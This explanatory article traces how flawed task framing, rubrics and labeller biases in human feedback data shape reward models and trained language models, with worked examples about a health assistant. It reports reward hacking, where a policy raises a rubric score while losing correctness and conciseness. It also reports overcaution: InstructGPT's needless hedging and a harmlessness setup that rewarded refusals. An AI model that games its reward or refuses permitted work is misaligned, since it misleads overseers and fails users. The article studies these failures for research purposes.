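# How errors in task wording, rubrics and contributor incentives pass from human-labelled data into trained models

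## How human judgements become a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. This makes it fluent but not especially good at answering questions. A second stage, post-training, shapes how it answers, and much of the guidance in that stage comes from people. They write example answers, choose the better of two attempts, or list the criteria a computer should use to mark an answer. A *contributor* is anyone a developer pays to do this work, and a *label* is any of their judgements used in training, whether a score, a choice or an answer key. Some errors in labels are accidental slips. Others come from a badly worded task, an incomplete marking scheme or a pay scheme that rewards the wrong effort, and these can push many contributors towards the same error. A model trained on those labels may learn the error as if it were the goal.

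A developer begins with a *target*, the quality the finished model should have. Staff turn the target into a *task framing*, which is the question, instructions, examples and context that a contributor sees. Contributors respond with labels. A reward model or a verifier then converts the labels into a *reward*, a number for each answer the model gives. A *reward model* is a second model that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks an answer against a key, a test or a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria). Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model, which researchers call the *policy* during this step, so that high-reward answers become more likely. The policy changes in response to the reward alone, and the reward reflects the target only indirectly, through the task framing and the labels.

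Suppose a developer wants an assistant for health questions to give answers that are correct, relevant to the person asking, and no longer than needed. One reason to include length in the target is that it can sway automated graders. This is why *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmarking project for medical AI, reports a length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, a test of 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric. A user writes, "I took ibuprofen an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take paracetamol too?" For most adults, the short answer "Yes, within the dose limits on each packet" is right.

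### What contributors write and choose

A contributor can write an answer for the model to imitate, called a *demonstration*. For example, a nurse writes a two-sentence answer to a question, and supervised training then adjusts the model to assign those words a higher probability after that question. The model imitates whatever the nurse wrote, including any needless caution or missing warning.

Good answers take time to write, and Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. So developers also collect *preferences*. The contributor sees the nurse's two sentences beside a six-paragraph reply that covers how each drug works and when to see a doctor, and clicks on the better one.

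Other contributors supply material for automatic checking. For an exam-style question ("How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets may an adult take in 24 hours?"), an answer key of 8 is enough. The headache question can be answered correctly in many different wordings, so a contributor writes a rubric: five points for saying that most adults can take the two drugs together, three for mentioning the dose limits, and two for explaining how the drugs differ. A verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of points earned.

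InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, set the pattern that later systems varied. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 hired contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised training, covering some 13,000 prompts. They then ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and those rankings trained a reward model. The reward model scored the language model's answers to a final 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels, and the language model was trained to raise those scores. The method worked well by its own measure, as contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

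Even so, the InstructGPT researchers openly described a gap between their target and their instructions. During training, they told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user. In the final evaluations, they told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". They had reasons (deciding when a model should refuse a user raised design questions they left for later), but the labels used to train the model reflected different priorities from those used to evaluate it. The health assistant's instructions could also conflict with its target. A developer who worries that answers will omit dose warnings might ask contributors to prefer "the more thorough answer", which would work against the aim of keeping answers brief.

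Mistakes at this point take time to notice. Lambert describes how a developer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions before collection starts. The data then arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and teams expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. In Lambert's rough timeline, the data doesn't visibly improve the model until the fourth or fifth week.

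The contributor who labels a reply is rarely the person who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had not written the prompts and could only infer what the user wanted. A contributor who reads the ibuprofen question without context may take it for a general enquiry about painkillers and favour the six-paragraph reply as more informative. A preference also carries less information than it seems to. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown. If both replies give the wrong dose, the contributor still has to pick one, which is then recorded as the preferred reply.

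### From labels to a reward

Clicks are not yet a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into scores. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a contributor chooses A is one half. If A is ahead by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it is ahead by two, about 88%. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices contributors actually made as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, that comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5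 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 11.5 and 10.5.

The formula also doesn't account for why contributors chose an answer. Suppose they pick the longer of two equally correct health answers three times out of four, perhaps because they take length as a sign of diligence. The best-fitting scores then put the longer answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points, the same lead it would have if contributors had picked it that often for its quality.

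Something like this probably happened with InstructGPT. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it because many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility may have led labellers to favour hedged answers, and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this explanation by changing the instruction and retraining, so it remains only plausible. The usual statistics would not have exposed the problem. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. Both figures measure consistency among labellers, so a shared preference for hedging would raise them.

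Much of the appeal of verifiers is that they don't rely on people's preferences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, say that preference-trained reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. But verifiers also make errors. A program that looks for the number 8 will reject "4 grams", which is the same daily dose of paracetamol. A language model used as a verifier would probably accept it, but might also accept an answer that never clearly states the dose. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, treat a perfect verifier as an unattainable ideal that both human graders and language models approximate.

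The balance between these methods has shifted a good deal since InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, and Plesner and colleagues call it the method of choice for drawing out reasoning ability. It was first used for mathematics and code, where an answer key or a test can show whether a response is correct. Gunjal and colleagues extended it to medicine and science by giving each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. They treat an answer key as the simplest rubric, one with a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which using keys for closed problems and rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

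Leading developers now build rewards from several parts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science questions, and a preference-trained reward model, with a penalty for excessive length, for tasks whose answers can't be checked. A separate judge marks research reports against a rubric. It could at first return "partially satisfied", but this middle verdict often differed from experts' judgements, so the developers reduced the scale to two values. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models. It uses rules and tests for easily checked tasks. For the rest, the model being trained also learns to act as the judge, guided by rubrics, so DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations.

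People still take part in the process, but at an earlier stage. Scale AI, which employs Gunjal and colleagues and has a commercial interest in the matter, describes the human role as changing from "preference labeler" to "architect of the evaluation criteria". Lambert adds that much other human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote most of the rubrics, working from reference answers. The resulting policy scored 35.9% on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The score was 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, and 34.8% when people wrote the rubrics.

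Training therefore depends on fewer human judgements, so an error in one can have a wider effect. A careless ranking in the InstructGPT data affected the comparisons for one prompt, and thousands of other rankings could offset it. But if a rubric omits a criterion, that criterion goes unscored every time the policy attempts the question. If the rubric came from a template, or from a language model that tends to write rubrics the same way, the whole collection may have the same gap.

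### From a reward to a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model or verifier scores it, and an update makes similar answers more or less likely. InstructGPT's version included a penalty for drifting too far from the model that supervised training had produced. Liu and colleagues explain that such penalties are common because reward models are imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may exploit their weaknesses instead of improving.

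Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper). The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

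Suppose the policy writes four answers to the headache question. A brief one confirms that the drugs can be taken together and gives the dose limits, which scores 8 points out of 10, or 0.8. A long one gives the same information, adds a paragraph on how the drugs differ, and scores 1.0. Two weak answers score 0.5 each. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the brief answer has an advantage of 0.47 and the long one 1.41. The brief answer best meets the developer's target, but training pushes three times as hard towards the long one, because a contributor assigned two points to explaining how the drugs differ and nobody wrote a criterion about length.

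A *proxy* is the score that training raises in place of the target, and *reward hacking* is raising that score while moving away from the target. This can happen with real medical rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions with a strong verifier. Language-model judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy to the model it started from, but those without the rubric preferred the starting model. Completeness had risen, but factual correctness, relevance and conciseness, which the health assistant's developer wanted, had fallen. The finding depends on those models' preferences, but it is a warning that a policy can score well on a rubric and still serve the rubric's purpose badly.

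Some errors cancel before they reach the policy, while the model learns others. If a lenient verifier adds a tenth of a point to all four headache answers, the average also rises by a tenth and every advantage stays the same. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores likewise makes no difference. A misclick on one comparison may also do little harm when many sound comparisons surround it. A shared preference for long answers is less likely to cancel because it biases many comparisons in the same direction. Statisticians would call the misclick random noise and the shared preference systematic error, and each stage of the pipeline can produce both.

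## Random noise and systematic error in labels

Suppose contributors read the health assistant's answers one at a time and mark each as safe or unsafe. Their errors are *random noise* if they are as likely to mislabel one unsafe answer as any other, and one safe answer as any other. A contributor who accidentally hits the wrong key on one answer in twenty produces this kind of error. Their errors are *systematic* if, among answers with the same true label, the chance of an error depends on some feature of the answer, so the same mistake recurs wherever that feature appears. For example, contributors might pass any answer ending in "ask your pharmacist", whether or not the dose is right.

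The same state of mind in a contributor can produce either random noise or systematic error. A tired person who clicks at random adds noise, but one who stops reading after the first paragraph introduces a systematic error, because mistakes further down go unnoticed and long answers gain an advantage.

### What random noise does to a label

Take a group of answers that look alike to the model, and let p be the share that are truly unsafe. Contributors wrongly mark a safe answer as unsafe with probability a (the false-positive rate) and wrongly mark an unsafe answer as safe with probability b (the false-negative rate). An "unsafe" label can come from an unsafe answer that they catch or from a safe one that they misjudge, so the observed chance of that label is

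q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

The relationship between p and q is linear. As long as a and b add up to less than one, q rises with p, so the noisy labels rank groups of answers in the same order as perfect labels would.

If both error rates equal e, the formula rearranges to q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). With 20% errors, a group that is 90% unsafe receives "unsafe" labels 74% of the time, and one that is 60% unsafe receives them 56% of the time. The more likely label stays the same for any e below one half, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, collecting more labels does not help because they carry no information.

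Unequal error rates cause more trouble, even though the noise is still random. A classifier normally returns "unsafe" when it estimates the chance of that label at more than one half. This happens when p, the true chance that an answer is unsafe, exceeds (½ − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the false-alarm rate and b is the miss rate. If contributors never raise a false alarm but miss 40% of unsafe answers, the threshold is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. A group in which 80% of the answers are unsafe then gets "unsafe" labels only 48% of the time, so the classifier treats those answers as safe. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 48% more precise. A developer who knew both rates could correct the error by lowering the cut-off to (1 + a − b)/2, here 30%, but the rates can't be worked out from the labels alone.

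### Why more contributors remove only some errors

The usual defence against careless labelling is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose five contributors judge each answer independently and each errs 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least three err, which happens about 5.8% of the time. With nine contributors, the figure falls to about 2%.

Suppose instead that the contributors are careful, but an instruction misleads all of them on the same 20% of answers. Each person is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is also wrong on that 20%, no matter how many people the developer hires. Two people who follow the misleading instruction agree on every answer, while two people who make independent errors at the same rate agree on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). A developer who chose between the two datasets by agreement would therefore choose the one with errors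 that a majority vote can't correct.

### Why a better fit reproduces a shared error

Classifiers and reward models usually learn by minimising *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label a contributor recorded. If contributors mark a group of answers "unsafe" with chance q, and the model predicts a chance of m, the average loss is

−q ln m − (1 − q) ln(1 − m)

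The formula for the loss doesn't include the correct answers. Setting its derivative to zero gives m = q, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly what the contributors do, and it rises as the prediction moves away in either direction.

The earlier contributors picked the longer of two equally correct answers three times out of four. A reward model that treats the answers as equal gives the longer one a 50% chance of being picked, and its average loss on such pairs is 0.693. A model that has learned the preference for length predicts 75% and has an average loss of 0.562, so training moves the model towards that prediction. On fresh comparisons from the same contributors, this would look like progress, because accuracy on such pairs rises from 50% to 75%. A larger model or a longer training run that lowers the loss further brings the predictions closer to the contributors' habits,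 including their mistaken preference for length.

### Noisy preferences and shifted preferences

The Bradley-Terry model shows the same contrast in reward points. If contributors click on the wrong answer 20% of the time, regardless of what the two answers contain, an answer with a two-point lead wins 73% of comparisons instead of 88%, and the best-fitting lead for that pair falls to about one point. A one-point lead falls to 0.57, and equal answers stay equal. The errors shrink the differences but don't change their order. Liu and colleagues describe a related model in which each contributor's reward differences are multiplied by a reliability factor, β. A careless contributor has a β near zero and chooses almost at random, but is still more likely to choose the better answer as long as β is positive.

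Labelling errors that lean in one direction can make a reward model prefer one of two equally good answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider two such answers, each of which should win half the time. Suppose a fifth of the judgements come from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first answer. Its overall chance of being chosen rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and a reward model that fits this exactly scores it ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, higher than the second. The gap is small, but it recurs on every pair of the same type, and reinforcement learning can enlarge it.

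More data makes a small systematic error easier for a reward model to learn. In 100 comparisons, chance typically moves the observed share of labels favouring one option by about five points, enough to hide a three-point error. In 10,000 comparisons, chance typically moves it by only half a point, so the model can learn the error reliably.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate the shift from the effect of correlation, since people often confuse the two. If contributors work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 supplies only about as much information as 48 independent people. This correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the size of the shift.

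Their wider hypothesis concerns *rater state*, their term for a contributor's mood, attention and self-control during the work. They suggest that people under sustained strain, for example after hours of reading about abuse, may come to favour answers that comfort the user first and leave practical advice for later. If many contributors work under the same conditions, averaging their labels would not remove this preference, and the reward model would learn it.

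The algebra is sound, but it starts from an assumed shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no contributors, labels or models, and they present their figures for the size of the shift and the correlation as illustrations. Most of the public evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show the same strain in people who compare chatbot answers. They offer five predictions and a plan for an audit. Testing the most direct prediction, that a preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, requires records that only AI companies and their vendors hold. The planned pilot would compare the emotional style of three versions of one open model, but they say it could not show that contributors' state caused any difference. Rater-state bias is therefore a plausible example of systematic error, but nobody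 has yet shown that it occurs in preference data.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted preference labels on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). In one condition they replaced some of the labels with random points on the scale. In the other, which they called "systematic shift", they moved labels by one point. They then trained a reward model on each version of the data and scored it on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Guessing scores about 0.5.

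| Share of labels altered | Random replacement | One-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The results in the random column are close to what the algebra predicts. A random point on the seven-point scale has a three-in-seven chance of falling on the correct side, the same chance of falling on the wrong side, and a one-in-seven chance of being neutral. So even when Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 75% of the labels with random ones, about 57% of the labels that were not originally neutral were still on the correct side, and only 32% were on the wrong side. The reward model could still learn from that margin. This agrees with earlier research summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, which found that neural networks often lose only a moderate amount of accuracy when many labels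 are randomly corrupted, but that standard training doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction.

The "systematic" error in the other column did almost no harm even when it affected every label, but by the definitions used here it was a mild form of random noise. Each altered label moved up or down one point with equal chance, so the errors had no overall direction. A one-point move also could not reverse a preference, since a +2 becomes +1 or +3 and a +1 becomes 0 or +2. Afsharrad and colleagues credit their method, which learns where the boundaries between the points lie, with absorbing the bias. That may have helped, but the labels also still contained nearly all the information about which answer was better. A test of systematic error would have moved labels in a consistent direction, such as towards the longer answer. The experiment also used only one language model and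 one dataset, and the score was slightly higher with every label shifted than with none, which suggests that small differences in the table mean little.

### When a model does better than its labellers

The log-loss argument applies to a model that fits its labels perfectly, but training usually stops well short of that. A language model has also learned a great deal from text before it is trained, briefly, on a limited number of labels. Where the labels conflict with what it has learned, it may never match them, and its answers can end up better than the labels. This is a serious objection to the claim that models learn labelling errors faithfully.

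In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea using small models as stand-ins for fallible people. They trained a small model, the *supervisor*, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the *student*, on those labels. They measured how much of the gap the student closed between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student scores 75%, but the student would have scored 90% with correct labels, it has closed half the gap.

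Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But they usually recovered only about 10% on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the tested task closest to the labels that shape a chatbot.

Burns and colleagues did not see this as an exception to the log-loss argument. They wrote that with unlimited data, simply fitting the supervisor's labels should lead to perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. Their students did better when training stopped early. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first but began to fall before it had seen all the training data once, as it started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a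 mathematical analysis of small image networks. When data is plentiful, the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the improvement.

The type of error in a set of labels matters as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. One contained random flips, and the other contained mistakes that the student model could reproduce exactly, because the supervisor model used a subset of the student's own features. Students trained on the random flips became much more accurate than their labels, while those trained on the reproducible mistakes barely improved on their supervisor. In another test, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and students began to copy these errors much sooner than they copied those of an ordinary small model. In the most extreme case, the researchers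 added the supervisor's opinion to the prompt ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"), so students could match the labels by repeating it. The share they recovered of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels then fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Later theory explains when each outcome occurs. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn by linear methods, such as fitting a final layer on top of fixed features. Such a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, so the supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how good the student will be. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 with the first group and 6 with the second, solely because the first group's largest mistakes lie outside what the student can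 represent.

The improvement can be large in favourable cases. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions in which the student's error scales with the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error quarters the student's. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data grows, even when the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. Both results concern simplified networks, and Oliveira and Paquette also identify conditions in which the student gains nothing.

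The student's gain over its supervisor is less dependable when the supervisor has learned a misleading shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the standard example of a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by whether the background is pasture or desert. Cows in deserts and camels in pastures are a minority of the pictures. The theory predicts that, given enough labels, the student will improve on its supervisor if this minority makes up the same share of both models' training data. The gain shrinks as the two shares move apart, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels. Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced pictures, giving the student a more balanced set reduced its gain. Better coverage of unusual cases doesn't help much if their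 labels come from a supervisor that rarely saw such cases.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. The supervisor, a small model, averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions, while a student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% before any training on the task. Training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels raised the student's score only to 74.7%, whereas correct labels raised it to 81.2%. The researchers then trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, which of its labels were right. Students trained on the labels that this network rated most likely to be right reached 80.9%, almost as good as with correct labels.

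However, the filter had to learn what a correct label looks like from a different set of questions with known answers. It also worked less well when the format of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A filter that needed no known answers and kept only the labels on which two supervisors agreed brought the student to 76.7%. Li and Cai's analysis helps explain why agreement has limits. Differences between supervisors reveal only the errors they don't share. They construct two situations in which two supervisors give identical labels on every item but the truth differs. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other, and the developer can't tell from the labels which situation applies.

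Models may copy human labellers' mistakes more easily than they copied the mistakes in these experiments. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models were not specifically trained to imitate small models, whereas future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

For the health assistant, the objection probably holds for some errors but not others. A few contributors may accept the wrong daily limit for paracetamol, but the model's earlier training data probably included the right figure many times, and a short period of further training may not displace it. The model is more likely to learn a preference for long answers, because length is among the easiest features for it to detect and its earlier training data doesn't specify how long this developer wants the answers to be.

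## How the wording of a task changes the labels

Careful people label the same answer differently when they are asked different questions. A nurse asked whether the two-sentence reply about ibuprofen and paracetamol leaves out any possible side effects should say yes, but the same nurse asked whether the reply is unsafe to send should say no. Both labels are correct, so a more attentive nurse would give the same ones. But if a developer wants to know which replies are unsafe and collects answers to the first question, the dataset will make short replies look less safe than they are.

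Unlike carelessness, which varies from person to person, the framing of a task is normally the same for everyone who works on it. Researchers can isolate its effect by giving the same items to different groups and changing only the framing. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The share of texts they labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and models trained on the five sets of labels differed in accuracy and in what they predicted. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found that splitting a hate-speech task across two screens instead of one also significantly changed the labels.

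### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Suppose a school bans meals that are high in sugar, contain a lot of fried food, or have less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. To find the meals that break this rule, a developer could ask people whether each feature is present and let a program apply the rule. Or the developer could show people the rule and ask whether a meal breaks it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two methods produce different labels, even though both apply the same rule.

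The researchers wrote four fictional codes, covering clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in flats and forum comments. Each code banned three features. They gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people labelled each item under each method. People in the factual group saw the features but not the rule, and a program recorded a violation if they ticked any feature. People in the rule group said whether the item broke the rule and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.

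The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. The factual questions usually produced more violations. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meal photographs, and for 63% of the meal photographs that divided the factual group. It was significant for only 3.5% of all comments.

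Mistaken ticks could explain part of the gap. If each of a meal's three features has a 10% chance of being ticked by mistake, a program that needs only one tick to fail a meal will fail 27% of acceptable meals. But the rule group also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the factual group did. The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told another factual group the purpose of the task, for example that meals should be "healthy and wholesome", so a lack of context does not fully explain it. Asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it. The researchers suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when their verdict could harm someone, but they did not test this explanation.

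They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against new verdicts from the rule group. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and produced more false alarms under all four codes. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from randomly corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on rule verdicts improved it by 5.5%.

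Collecting more than the 20 labels each item had under each method would not have helped, because the people giving factual labels were answering a different question. A developer who wanted to detect fried food would do better with the factual labels. The gap may be a different size in other data, because the researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, and clear cases would probably have shown less disagreement.

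### Examples that contributors copy

Instructions usually include a few examples, and contributors who write material for a dataset tend to imitate their form. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets of questions that test language understanding. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's examples appeared in 73% of those examples and in about 60% of the questions that contributors wrote. One dataset was meant to test common sense about how long events last. All three of its examples used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the contributors' questions.

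"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To separate the influence of the examples from that of the subject, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples. With examples, 68% of the duration questions followed the "how long" pattern, compared with 38% without them. In a second task, which tests whether a reader can work out who or what a passage refers to, the share of questions asking "What is the name" was 32% with examples and 8% without. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without examples. Ten people is a small sample, but the differences are large. The 38% of duration questions that followed the pattern without examples suggest that part of it comes from the subject.

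The copying affected what models learned and how good they appeared to be. For seven of the datasets, the researchers trained models on only the questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 points out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. In a numerical reasoning dataset, the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. Training on all the questions closed the gap in that dataset (76.0 with the pattern and 78.9 without), so the questions without the pattern were not inherently harder. Across the seven datasets, however, a gap of four points remained. Contributors had written the test questions from the same instructions as the training questions, so the pattern dominated both sets and the overall test score overstated the models' ability.

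Larger models did better in one of the two model families tested, but in the other both sizes scored about 10% lower on questions without the pattern. All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and current models learn from far more varied language before being trained on such a dataset. The dataset would still contain few examples without the pattern. If every example in the health assistant's instructions begins "Can I take", contributors will write few messages like "gave my son two spoons of the syrup and he's still hot", and the assistant will have few of them to learn from.

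### What "better" means to a contributor

A contributor who picks the better of two answers has to decide what "better" means. It can refer to a result or to the decision that led to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that winning the lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. They tested whether the wording of the question leads people towards one meaning or the other.

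Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to make a delivery, then compared pairs of partial routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the groups differed only in the question.

The "outcomes" wording moved choices slightly but statistically significantly towards the route that had earned more points. The "decision-making" wording moved them towards the route with sounder moves, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. Reward functions learned from either set of labels led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from answers to the neutral question, provided the learning algorithm assumed that people had judged by the criterion named in the question.

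The researchers could not always predict what a new wording would do. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each route ended up. The only significant shift was towards the route with sounder moves, which was not the effect they wanted. Each group had only nine or ten people, and a delivery game differs greatly from a conversation about medicines. But the experiment changed only the question and traced its effect to the learned reward, which few other experiments do.

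Contributors' beliefs about the model can also change which answer they prefer. Suppose a video ends just as a self-driving car pulls out to overtake a lorry. Completing the manoeuvre earns 10 points, crashing loses 50, and staying behind the lorry scores zero. A contributor who believes the car succeeds 95% of the time values overtaking at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 points and prefers it, while one who believes it succeeds 70% of the time values overtaking at −8 points and prefers to wait. They disagree even though they want the same thing and have watched the same video. If the true figure is 70%, the first contributor's labels will train the car to attempt manoeuvres it can't manage reliably.

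*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) analyses this mismatch between what labellers believe a model can do and what it can actually do, and tests whether these beliefs affect their preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. A control group read ordinary instructions about improving a self-driving car. Two other groups also saw a video and a question, designed to make one group think the car was safe and the other think it was unsafe. The preferences of these two groups differed (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. So beliefs about a model can shift preferences, but the study doesn't show that ordinary instructions leave people with the wrong beliefs, or that rewording the instructions would help. For example, a contributor who trusts the health assistant's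 arithmetic might prefer a reply that works out a child's dose from the child's weight, while one who doubts it might prefer a reply that tells the parent to check the packet.

### What one overall question misses

Many preference tasks ask for a single overall judgement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which faults affect this judgement. One group of contributors rated 900 texts, mostly written by models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while a factual error lowered it by only about a third of a point.

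A second experiment suggests that contributors often fail to notice factual errors. The researchers told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without telling the contributors, and then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Contributors reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found in every style, by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers in the models' usual style and 22 for authoritative ones. Contributors also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than the usual ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

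Asking about accuracy separately would not entirely solve this. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed contributors an answer to a different prompt. The mismatch did not make the facts less accurate, and the instructions told contributors to judge facts on their own merits, but contributors still marked such answers as less factual. Their general impression of the answer seems to have influenced their judgement of its accuracy.

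It is less certain that training passes this error on to a model. Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. But the two models differed in other ways, two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The models are also several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, though checking a fact still takes more effort than noticing a confident tone. Contributors may also favour hedged answers when the instructions encourage it, as InstructGPT's labellers seem to have done.

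### How a question about harm rewarded refusals

The question put to contributors can leave a model without examples of good behaviour, as an early case at Anthropic shows. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness labels, contributors tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. Training treated the other reply as the better one.

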